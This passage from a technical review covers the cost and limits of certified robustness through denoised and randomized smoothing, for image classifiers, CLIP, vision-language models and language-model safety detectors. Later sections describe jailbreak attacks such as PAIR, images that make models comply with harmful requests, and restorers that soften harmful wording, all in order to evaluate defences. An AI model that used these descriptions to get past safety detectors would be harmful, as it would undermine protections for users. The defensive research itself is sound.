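At 564 seconds per image, certifying 1,000 ImageNet images on one A6000 takes about six and a half days. Testing the usual three noise levels takes almost 20 days. Certifying the full validation set of 50,000 images would take about 11 months at a single noise level.

This probably explains why so many ImageNet results rest on 100, 500 or 1,000 images. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of images, so cutting it from 1.6 points at 1,000 images to 0.5 would take 10,000 images and 65 days. Many disputed differences between methods are too small to measure with the computing time available.

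Each copy takes less computation on CIFAR-10, but researchers usually use ten times as many copies. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 images per second on an A100, or about two minutes for the 100,000 copies of one test image. They certified all 10,000 test images, which at that rate takes 14 days on one card for each noise level.

Certifying DensePure's 500 ImageNet images at three noise levels would take about ten years on a single A6000 GPU. Splitting the work across many GPUs makes the experiment possible, but few groups could repeat it.

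### Training

Salman and colleagues trained their ImageNet denoiser on squared error for 8.8 hours, using four V100 cards. Fine-tuning it on the stability objective took another 36 hours with a ResNet-18 as the guiding classifier, or 42 hours with a ResNet-50. Training one denoiser therefore took between 180 and 204 card-hours, and each noise level requires a separate denoiser. On CIFAR-10, squared-error training of the smallest denoiser took 47 minutes on one P100, and stability training from scratch took about ten hours.

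DDS doesn't require training a denoiser, because it uses a diffusion model that has already been trained. But certifying about 1,300 ImageNet images with DDS takes 200 hours on one A6000, as many card-hours as training a denoiser would have taken. This comparison is rough because the cards differ, and it leaves out the time needed to run the 2020 denoiser, a much smaller network.

Methods that fine-tune the classifier reintroduce training. The ImageNet run by Jang and colleagues took about 51 hours on four GPUs, roughly as many GPU-hours as training one of the 2020 denoisers. Carlini and colleagues call fine-tuning on denoised images negligible, while Zhang and colleagues call it quite expensive, but they are describing different datasets. At the speeds measured on the A6000, denoising every training image once takes 45 seconds for CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) and 20 hours for ImageNet (1.3 million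 images). Fine-tuning usually needs many such passes, each with fresh noise.

### Predicting a label in use

A deployed system that needs only a label can use far fewer copies. Carlini and colleagues give ten as an example, but at the usual error probability of 0.001, the prediction test described in the background section needs at least eleven votes, all for the same label. If two labels were equally likely, ten votes would all agree with probability 1/512, or about 0.002, so the test abstains even when all ten agree.

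The next table gives the time for one prediction on an A6000 with a ResNet-50, calculated from the same measurements.

| Noisy copies | DDS | DensePure, published settings |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.6 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 100 | 5.6 seconds | 37 minutes |
| 1,000 | 56 seconds | 6 hours |

Cohen and colleagues found in their tests that voting over fewer noisy samples leads to more abstentions. Even the fastest entry in the table takes about 500 times as long as classifying the image once with the ResNet-50 alone.

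A prediction from 11 copies also comes without a radius. To find how large a change a particular image can withstand, the system has to run the full certification.

### What extra computation buys

Zhang and colleagues tested several systems with the same ResNet-50 architecture, so accuracy can be compared with time. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet as a percentage. The time of 39 seconds for the small version of DiffSmooth is a calculated figure.

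| System with a ResNet-50 | Time per image | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noise, no denoiser | 11 s | 48.6 | 37.0 | 25.4 |
| SmoothAdv, no denoiser | 11 s | 52.6 | 42.2 | 34.6 |
| DDS, ordinary classifier | 564 s | 49.0 | 33.0 | 22.2 |
| DiffSmooth, noise-trained, 500 copies, 20 draws | 39 s | 53.8 | 41.8 | 30.6 |
| DiffSmooth, noise-trained, 10,000 copies, 21 draws | 776 s | 57.8 | 44.2 | 36.8 |
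| DiffSmooth, SmoothAdv, 10,000 copies, 21 draws | 776 s | 59.2 | 48.2 | 39.6 |

DDS takes 51 times as long as a noise-trained classifier and certifies about as many images at radius 0.5 and fewer at the larger radii, so the extra time brings no benefit to someone who can train the classifier. It is worthwhile when the classifier has to stay as it is, or when a classifier is available that is much stronger than any trained on noise. Replacing the ResNet-50 in DDS with BEiT-Large raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 22 points without requiring more denoiser calls.

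The small version of DiffSmooth gains the most certified accuracy in the table for the computing time it adds. It takes 28 seconds longer than the noise-trained classifier and gains about five points at every radius. Increasing the number of copies from 500 to 10,000 multiplies the time by 20 and adds another two to six points.

DensePure makes 400 times as many denoiser calls as the rerun of DDS on the same test, and certifies 3.8 points more at radius 0.5, 7.2 more at 1.0 and 11.2 more at 2.0. A 400-fold increase is between eight and nine doublings, so each doubling of the calls adds on average about half a point at radius 0.5 and 1.3 points at 2.0. Most of the benefit comes early, since the gains had nearly levelled off at 40 votes.

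Too small a vote can even lower certified accuracy. In the A800 tests, DensePure with five votes of five steps each took 13 times as long as DDS. Its certified accuracy was 3.6 points higher at radius 0.5, but three points lower at 1.0 and five points lower at 1.5. Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, found that ten votes of two steps each beat DDS with two convolutional classifiers. Their larger vote and fewer random steps may both have helped, but they also used different classifiers.

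### Producing a sharp image in one call

The deterministic sampler that Carlini and colleagues tried makes 35 calls per copy, so it would need 3.5 million calls for 100,000 copies of a CIFAR-10 image. The consistency model of Li and colleagues makes one call per copy, so it needs 100,000.

The consistency model gained 6.8 points over one-shot denoising at radius 0.5 with no extra calls, while DensePure used 400 times as many calls as its own DDS baseline to gain 8.4 points over it. The consistency model therefore improves results far more per call, provided that one has already been trained for the dataset.

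### Removing the denoiser: the Robust Representation Consistency Model

Dropping the diffusion model saves more computation. The Robust Representation Consistency Model (rRCM) is a vision Transformer that takes the noisy copy and returns a label in one call. Its training uses an idea from diffusion models, that versions of an image at different noise levels lie on one path.

Pretraining needs no labels and works in four steps:

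1. Take a batch of clean images and pick two neighbouring noise levels.
2. For each image, draw one sample of noise and add it at both strengths, which gives two points on roughly the same path.
3. Run the network on all of them to get a representation of each, a list of numbers.
4. Adjust the network so that the two representations of one image become similar, and those of different images become dissimilar.

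Let s_ij be the cosine similarity between the representation of image i at the higher noise level and that of image j at the lower one. The loss for image i is

−ln(exp(s_ii/0.2) / sum over j of exp(s_ij/0.2)).

For example, if an image has a similarity of 0.8 with its partner and 0.2 and 0 with two others, the fraction is 0.94 and the loss is 0.07. The loss would be 1.1 if all three similarities were equal. A second loss of the same kind compares differently cropped and recoloured versions of the clean images. Without it, the network tended to learn trivial representations.

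Pretraining ties each noise level to the next, which gradually draws the representation of a very noisy image towards that of the clean one. The model is then fine-tuned on labelled images, separately for each noise level. The fine-tuning loss rewards the right label, agreement between two noisy copies of an image, and confident predictions. The designers had difficulty training a vision Transformer with this loss alone, but after pretraining it learned smoothly.

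The rRCM paper compares rRCM with the denoise-then-classify systems on 500 ImageNet images, with all timings measured on one A800 GPU. DDS and DensePure used an ordinary classifier the same size as the smaller rRCM model, and DiffSmooth used a version of that classifier trained with noise. The table gives certified accuracy as a percentage.

| System | Noisy copies | Time per image | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
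|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS | 10,000 | 3 min 52 s | 61.0 | 41.4 | 28.0 | 21.2 |
| DiffSmooth, 15 draws | 10,000 | 5 min 35 s | 62.2 | 36.4 | 28.2 | 21.6 |
| DensePure, 5 votes of 5 steps | 10,000 | 52 min 20 s | 64.6 | 38.4 | 23.0 | 18.4 |
| rRCM, 90 million parameters | 10,000 | 6 s | 62.6 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 27.0 |
| rRCM, 90 million parameters | 100,000 | 53 s | 63.0 | 45.6 | 34.8 | 28.0 |
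| rRCM, 177 million parameters | 100,000 | 1 min 41 s | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 |

With the same number of copies, rRCM is 39 times as fast as DDS and more accurate, especially at large radii. Its designers report an average saving of 85-fold. On CIFAR-10 the speed-up is smaller, with rRCM taking 16 seconds and DDS taking 52.

The accuracy comparison depends on the classifier in the DDS system. With BEiT-Large, Carlini and colleagues reached 71.1% at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at 1.0, respectively seven and three points more than the larger rRCM. At 1.5 and 2.0, the larger rRCM is ahead by two to three points, a lead about the size of the sampling error.

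On CIFAR-10, the accuracies listed for DDS and DiffSmooth match results from Zhang and colleagues, but they are not the best results for either method. At radius 0.5, the fine-tuned Wide-ResNet of Carlini and colleagues, which also used no extra data, reached a certified accuracy of 63.8%, compared with 62.8% for DiffSmooth with a SmoothAdv classifier and 61.4% for rRCM. At radius 1.0, DiffSmooth reached 41.2%, rRCM 39.2% and the Wide-ResNet 36.4%. So rRCM roughly matches the diffusion systems on this dataset and takes much less compute to run.

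The method uses most of its compute in training. Pretraining on ImageNet takes 600,000 steps with 4,096 images each, or about 1,900 passes through the training set, compared with 25 passes for the 2020 denoiser. Fine-tuning adds 150 passes for each noise level, though one run can sometimes serve two levels. The larger network, fine-tuned at σ = 1.0 and used at σ = 0.5, reached 59.4% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, against 59.2% for the version fine-tuned at σ = 0.5. When used at σ = 0.25, it was about four points behind the version fine-tuned at that level.

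The method in the 2026 paper *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, mentioned in the section on fine-tuning, also trades some accuracy for a large gain in speed.

### Using fewer copies

A smaller sample reduces the compute any system needs, often with only a modest loss of certified accuracy. When rRCM used 10,000 noisy copies instead of 100,000, it ran nine times as fast and its certified accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. With 500 copies and 20 draws, DiffSmooth with BEiT-Large still certified 75.0% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 77.2% for the full version, but at radius 1.5 the same reduction lowered certified accuracy by almost 13 points.

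The losses are larger there because almost all the copies in a small sample must get the same label. To certify a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25, the classifier can give a different label to about 180 of 10,000 copies (1.8%), but to only two of 500 (0.4%).

Each radius also requires a minimum number of copies. The next table gives this minimum for radii expressed as multiples of the noise level, assuming every copy gets the same label and the error probability is 0.001. The times are for DDS with a ResNet-50 on an A6000.

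| Certified radius | Copies needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 | 2 seconds |
| 2σ | 301 | 17 seconds |
| 3σ | 5,114 | 5 minutes |
| 4σ | about 218,000 | 3.4 hours |

Better hardware reduces the time per copy but cannot change the middle column. Moving from the A6000 to the A800, for example, more than halved the time for DDS. The copies are independent, so a provider can also spread them over many cards. A hundred A6000s would finish a DDS certificate in about six seconds, but the total computation, and therefore most of the bill, would stay the same.

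Raising the accepted error probability from 0.001 to 0.01 reduces every number in the middle column by a third. A provider can save more computation by abstaining early on images that are unlikely to be certified. If the first 100 copies show a divided vote, the system can abstain at once, and the guarantee remains valid because the system claims no radius when it abstains. Adding copies until the result looks good enough is unsafe unless the confidence bound accounts for every check of the count, because each check is another chance to produce a false certificate.

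## Certifying vision-language and language models

Denoised smoothing seems well suited to large AI models, which most users can access only by sending queries. The certificate requires only the model's answers, so the method works regardless of the model's size and without access to its weights. Researchers also keep improving denoisers, mainly to generate better images and text rather than to increase robustness. A more accurate model behind the denoiser should improve the certificates without further work, as happened when BEiT-Large replaced a ResNet-50. If all of this holds for larger and more general models, certificates should improve as AI in general does.

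### CLIP with a text-to-image denoiser

CLIP is an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions. To classify an image, it compares the image with one caption per class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest match. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training examples for the new classes. Denoised smoothing had relied on diffusion models trained on the same kind of images the classifier handles, but a CLIP user may want to classify very different kinds of images, such as food and satellite pictures.

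*Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a denoiser with similarly broad training, a diffusion model that generates images from text. Many such models, including Stable Diffusion, compress an image into a shorter code and remove noise from the code, so they can't directly clean an image with noisy pixels. Choi and colleagues instead use the type that works on pixels in stages, such as DeepFloyd-IF. Its first stage generates a small image, and later super-resolution stages enlarge it. Choi and colleagues chose a super-resolution stage as the denoiser because it is more likely to preserve an image's existing content than to invent something new.

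A super-resolution network takes two inputs, the large image it is denoising and an enlarged copy of the small one, each with its own timestep. Choi and colleagues use the same noisy photograph for both. They calculate the first timestep from σ in the usual way and multiply it by 1.8 to get the second. The second input is normally blurry from enlargement, and the higher timestep makes the network smooth away more of the photograph's fine noise. At σ = 0.5, the factor of 1.8 raised CLIP's certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 to 29.2%, from 16.4% with equal timesteps.

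The system works without further training, but Choi and colleagues also adapt it to each task, using only the names of the classes:

1. Generate a few reference pictures with the text-to-image model from prompts that contain the class names.
2. Fine-tune the denoiser on these pictures with DreamBooth, a method that ties a set of pictures to a made-up word. An extra loss term rewards denoised pictures that the classifier labels correctly.
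3. Freeze the denoiser and fine-tune the classifier on denoised versions of the same pictures.

One round of adaptation works for all noise levels. Choi and colleagues call the method data-free, meaning it uses no photographs from the task. However, they chose the factor of 1.8 by testing CLIP on a small set of ImageNet images. The adaptation requires derivatives of the classifier, so a customer who can only send queries would have to use the unadapted version.

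The next table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, with this denoiser and with the ImageNet diffusion model that Carlini and colleagues used. The second column shows the classifier's accuracy without any defence.

| System on ImageNet | Ordinary accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, text-to-image denoiser | 58.2 | 29.6 | 17.6 |
| CLIP, text-to-image denoiser, adapted | 58.2 | 34.2 | 20.6 |
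| CLIP, ImageNet diffusion model | 58.2 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| ResNet-50, text-to-image denoiser | 74.4 | 47.0 | 27.4 |
| ResNet-50, text-to-image denoiser, adapted | 74.4 | 50.4 | 34.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet diffusion model | 74.4 | 49.2 | 33.2 |

Without adaptation, the general-purpose denoiser is at most about two points behind the specialised one at radius 0.5, and up to six points behind at 1.0. After adaptation, it is slightly ahead throughout. The percentages are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 test images and a standard error of about two points, so most of these leads could be due to chance. Still, a network built to enlarge pictures has matched one trained on ImageNet, which supports the claim that progress in image generation also produces better denoisers.

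The table also shows that the classifier's clean accuracy carries over to its certified accuracy. The ResNet-50 is 16 points more accurate than CLIP on clean ImageNet images, and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 17 points higher with the same unadapted denoiser. Certified accuracy depends on how well the classifier does the specific task, so CLIP scores lower here despite being newer and more versatile.

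On other collections of images, results vary widely. The table gives the certified accuracy of the adapted system with CLIP, in per cent.

| Images | CLIP's ordinary accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (STL) | 97.8 | 66.0 | 41.2 |
| Pets | 85.7 | 60.8 | 46.5 |
| Food | 83.0 | 45.7 | 28.9 |
| Cars | 52.7 | 28.4 | 18.9 |
| Textures (DTD) | 37.8 | 23.0 | 18.2 |
| Satellite photographs (EuroSAT) | 42.6 | 11.0 | 5.0 |
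| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 27.3 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Crop diseases | 20.9 | 4.3 | 0.8 |

Over eight standard datasets, including the first five in the table, certified accuracy averages 44.5% at radius 0.5 and 31.4% at radius 1.0, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 70.3%. These guaranteed accuracies are higher than the 36.8% and 16.1% that a version of CLIP, adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet by another group, achieved under actual attacks of the same sizes.

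The results in the last three rows are much worse. The 11% of images certified on EuroSAT is barely above the 10% or so that a system would certify by always giving the same answer, since the dataset has ten classes. No ready-made diffusion model exists for specialised images like these, and a text-to-image model has not yet proved an adequate substitute.

### Turning a written answer into a vote

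A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. Smoothing needs votes for a fixed set of labels, but the model will rarely write the same sentence for two noisy copies of an image. If every distinct sentence counted as a label, hardly any answer would win a majority.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, add a second model as a judge, which sorts each answer into a category. They describe three uses:

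- For content moderation, the judge labels each answer harmful or harmless.
- For a robot that follows written commands, it matches each answer to one of the robot's possible actions, such as opening the gripper.
- For open questions, it compares each new answer with the earlier ones. If the meaning is the same, the earlier answer gets another vote, and otherwise the new answer starts its own category.

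The judge can make mistakes. Let p be the true share of harmless answers and q the share that the judge labels harmless. If the judge is wrong with probability ε in both directions, then q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, which gives

p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

For example, if q is 0.9 and ε is 0.05, the true share is 0.944. Under this assumption, random errors always move a majority share closer to one half. Seferis and colleagues therefore conclude that q is a safe lower bound on p even if ε is unknown, as long as ε is below one half.

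The conclusion fails if the judge makes one kind of error more often than the other. Suppose it misses 10% of harmful answers but never flags a harmless one. A q of 0.9 then overstates the true share, which is 0.889. It is safer to treat the judge as part of the base classifier, as denoised smoothing does with the denoiser. The theorem then covers the judge's verdict without any assumption about the judge's errors, but the verdict may still be wrong.

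For open-ended questions, the procedure in the paper uses the same noisy copies to find the most common answer and to count its votes, which biases the count upward. Counting the votes on a second batch of noisy copies, as is standard, would remove this bias. The judge would compare each new answer with the most common answer from the first batch.

Seferis and colleagues tested the open model LLaVA 1.6, with Google's Gemma 2 as the judge. They used harmful requests from an earlier study, which had shown that an altered image can make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, even if the image is unrelated to them. They added noise with σ = 0.5 to the image and left the text unchanged. The average certified radius was similar to that of image classifiers. One of the four requests they show in detail got no certificate, because LLaVA gave mostly harmful answers to the noisy copies.

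They used no denoiser. LLaVA could probably do without one because the text of the request, which has no noise added, is enough to trigger a refusal. A question about what the image shows would be a harder test, and a denoiser might help there.

The guarantee applies to the majority verdict, not to any single answer. If 97.7% of the answers are harmless, the certified radius is 2σ. An attack of length σ could lower the harmless share to 84%, and one close to 2σ could lower it to just over half. A system that shows its user one answer could therefore give a harmful one quite often without violating the certificate. To guarantee that 99% of answers stay harmless after an attack of length σ, the share before the attack would have to be at least 99.96%.

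Seferis and colleagues leave text perturbations for future work. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) studies smoothing for mixed kinds of perturbation.

### Filling in masked words

Smoothing for text usually hides words at random instead of adding Gaussian noise, because a word can't change by a small amount. The certificate gives the number of words an attacker can replace without changing the label.

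*Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses one language model as both denoiser and classifier. The method replaces random words of a sentence with a mask symbol, and the model fills in the gaps and then classifies the completed sentence. A vote over many masked copies decides the label. The method needs no training and no access to the model's weights.

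An attack can affect a masked copy only if at least one of the replaced words is still visible. Let Δ be the probability of this. The winning label's share p can fall by at most Δ, so the label is safe if

p − Δ > 0.5.

Take a sentence of 20 words and hide 18 of them in each copy. A single replaced word is visible in 10% of the copies, and at least one of two replaced words is visible in 19.5%. If the correct label gets 80% of the votes, it keeps at least 60.5% after an attack on two words. If the system hides only ten words, a single replaced word is visible in half of the copies, and no vote share is large enough for a certificate. (Some earlier work multiplies Δ by an estimated factor below 1, which gives larger radii but makes the guarantee depend on the estimate.)

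Large certificates thus require hiding most of the sentence, which leaves the model few words to classify from. Zhang and colleagues tested Alpaca, an open language model, on 100 examples each of film-review sentiment and news topics, with 500 masked copies per example. They considered attacks that replace between 1% and 10% of the words. For attacks on 5% of the words (one word in a sentence of 20), certified accuracy was 11.5% higher with denoising than without it on the reviews and 26.3% higher on the news. These seem to be relative gains, like the others in the paper.

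When the system masks at least 70% of the words, it deletes the mask symbols and classifies the remaining words instead of restoring the hidden ones, because the model can no longer guess the original meaning. For attacks on 6% or more of the words, the best mask rate was at least 80% on both datasets, so the largest certificates come from deletion. A better restorer would improve them only if it could reconstruct a sentence from a fifth of its words.

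In *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) also tested the method against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. The chat model Vicuna refused 28% of harmful requests under PAIR, an attack that rewrites prompts automatically. With 30% of the words masked and restored, it refused 68%, even though the attack targeted the defended system. These refusal rates are empirical, not certified.

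### Certifying a detector of harmful prompts

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) obtained certificates related to jailbreaks for a safety detector, a language model instructed to label each request safe or unsafe. Huanran Chen also led the earlier work on certified diffusion classifiers. Chen and colleagues also describe how to certify a chat model's own answers, but they expect useful guarantees to be hard to obtain.

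The system changes each token (a word or part of a word) with probability β, either masking it or replacing it with a random token. A restorer then tries to recover the original text, and the detector labels the result. The main restorer is a diffusion language model, which learns to undo these changes much as an image diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise.

Suppose that an attacker replaces d tokens. With masking, a noisy copy is unaffected only if the masks happen to cover all d of them, which has probability β^d. If the detector flags a share pA of the copies before the attack, then

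share flagged after the attack ≥ pA − (1 − β^d).

This bound shrinks quickly with each replacement. With β = 0.1, even a detector that flags every copy of the original is only guaranteed to flag at least 10% of the copies after one replacement and 1% after two. If it flags 90% at first, the bound is zero after one replacement. By comparison, under Gaussian noise, a label with 60% of the votes still has a certified radius of 0.25σ.

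A majority vote is therefore useless in this setting. Chen and colleagues instead count a prompt as harmful if the detector flags at least 0.0046% of its noisy copies. They chose this threshold using harmless prompts from a public test set. When the detector flagged none of 100,000 noisy copies of such a prompt, they could conclude with 99% confidence that the true share of flagged copies was below 0.0046%. They did not measure the false-alarm rate on separate prompts. A deployed system would also need about 100,000 copies without a single flag to clear a harmless prompt with the same confidence.

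The table gives the average number of replacements the certificates cover for 50 harmful requests, with β = 0.1. The last column shows results for random changes to characters instead of tokens, and it counts replaced characters.

| Detector | Random tokens | Masked tokens | Random characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.02 | 2.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.54 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.86 | 1.92 | 3.24 |
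| Vicuna-7B | 1.02 | 1.00 | 2.25 |

On average, the certificates cover one or two tokens. Raising the threshold from 0.0046% to 10% reduces them all to zero in the six token-level configurations that Chen and colleagues checked.

Better models bring only small gains here because, under the formula, even a perfect detector cannot certify more than four tokens with masking at β = 0.1 and this threshold. GPT-4o is much more capable than Llama-2-7B, but its certificates cover at most 0.16 tokens more. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request three times to make it longer and easier to recognise, the average for Llama-3-8B rose to 3.94, just below the limit. A higher β raises this limit but hides more of the request. On the original requests, raising β to 0.5 lowered the average from 1.82 to 0.94.

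The choice of restorer matters more, and a more capable general model is not always a better denoiser. Vicuna and Llama-3 followed the instructions for restoring text so poorly that the certified radius fell to zero. When restoring masked tokens, GPT-4o raised the average radius from 1.82 to 2.76. But with random replacements, where nothing marks the altered tokens, GPT-4o reached only 1.42, compared with 1.54 for the much more specialised diffusion model, because GPT-4o tended to change too many words and often turned harmful ones into harmless ones.

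Chen and colleagues also certified changes to the text after the request, which many jailbreaks exploit. They added padding at the end and applied noise only after the tenth token. With β = 0.25, the certificates covered an average of about 6.5 replaced tokens in that region. The certificates do not cover appended text of arbitrary length.

### Why word counts and pixel distances miss many harms

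In text, a larger certified radius is not always desirable. If a request is harmful only because it combines a certain action with a certain target, replacing those two words can make it harmless, and a correct detector should then change its answer. Chen and colleagues marked the words essential to the harmful meaning in each of their 50 requests and calculated that a detector that classifies requests by meaning could tolerate 2.12 replaced tokens on average.

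The certificates in the table are already close to this limit, and GPT-4o as a restorer exceeded it with 2.76. GPT-4o probably put back some harmful words that the attacker had removed, so the detector flagged requests that were no longer harmful. A restorer can also make a harmful request look innocent. In one example from the paper, the diffusion restorer changed "hack into" a network to "log into" it.

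The number of replaced tokens is also a poor measure of an attacker's effort. A paraphrase can change almost every token and keep the meaning, while a single token such as "not" can reverse it. The certificates do not cover inserted or deleted tokens, which shift the rest of the text, or the long, natural-sounding prompts that people write to make a model break its rules.

A certificate for a vision-language model covers small pixel changes to one image, but an attacker can usually choose a completely different image or rewrite the question. The guarantee is most relevant when the attacker can alter an existing image only slightly, for example to avoid notice.

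### What 10,000 queries cost

Providers usually charge by the token, so the cost of a certificate is

number of queries × tokens per query × price per token.

Suppose an image and a question together count as 1,000 tokens. Certifying one image with 10,000 noisy copies then takes 10 million tokens, which would cost $50 at a price of $5 per million. A test set of 1,000 images would cost $50,000 at a single noise level. A judge that reads each answer adds another 10,000 calls per image.

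Text queries are shorter, but the weak bound requires more of them. Chen and colleagues used a million noisy copies of each prompt. If the detector's instructions and the request total 200 tokens, certifying one prompt takes 200 million tokens, which costs $1,000 at the same price. Computing their full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight H800 graphics cards. With 10,000 copies instead of a million, the average radius across the six configurations fell from about 1.6 to 1.4 tokens.

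Masking requires less computation for short prompts. A 12-token request has only 4,096 possible masked versions. If the restorer and detector are deterministic, querying each version once is enough to calculate pA exactly.

Seferis and colleagues show how much a smaller sample saves for images. If most images have a clear majority, they estimate that n copies give a fraction of about

1 − 5.4/√n

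of the radius that unlimited copies would give, at an error probability of 0.001. This comes to 46% for 100 copies, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. In their tests with LLaVA, 100 copies indeed gave about half the radius of 10,000. They took 2.8 seconds on four A100 graphics cards, compared with 1.6 seconds for an ordinary answer, while 1,000 copies took 38 seconds. A hundred queries for half the radius would cost $0.50 in the example above, which is affordable for an important decision but not for every request.

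A customer who pays for 10,000 queries also needs the model to stay the same throughout. Suppose the provider installs a new version halfway through, and the old version gives the winning label to 99% of the noisy copies while the new one gives it to 90%. The combined share is 94.5%, which would give a radius of 0.40 at σ = 0.25, but the new version alone supports only 0.32. The model's answers can be random, since the theorem allows a random base classifier, but their probabilities have to stay fixed. Access to a fixed version of the model would avoid the problem.

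### The dispute over what a certificate is worth

In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025), Andrew Cullen and colleagues at the University of Melbourne and Australia's DST Group argue against relying on certificates. They point out that the certified radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different label, though researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The correct labels are known in a test set, but when a model is in use, nobody knows whether an incoming image is clean or already altered. An altered image with a wrong label can also have a large certificate.

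The certificate still rules out some attacks. If an image arrives with a certified radius of 0.5, every image within that distance has the same label. That includes the original if an attacker altered it by less than 0.5, so such an attack cannot have changed the label. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but a real attacker has no reason to stay within the certified distance.

They also warn that certificates can do harm. An attacker who can see the radius learns where not to search for adversarial examples, so they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. They worry more that people will take the word "guarantee" at face value and neglect other protections, which they call "security theater". They argue that this false sense of security could outweigh the benefit of partial protection. They ask researchers to report how much compute their methods use in a comparable way, test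 on more realistic data, and explain what a given radius means for a particular use.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends research on ℓp certification. It treats resistance to small perturbations as a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters. Passing this test does not make a model safe, but a model that fails against invisible changes is unlikely to be safe against larger ones. The paper also argues that certification ends the cycle in which each new attack defeats the last defence. DiffPure supports this point, since its measured robustness fell repeatedly as attacks improved. The paper also disputes the common belief that robustness must reduce accuracy.

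The defence is convincing for images, where a change of length 0.5 almost never alters what a picture shows, so a correct classifier should ignore it. It is weaker for text, because replacing two words can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, and a detector that gave both the same answer would be wrong about one of them. A minimal requirement for language models would have to be based on meaning, and no smoothing method yet certifies against changes measured by meaning.
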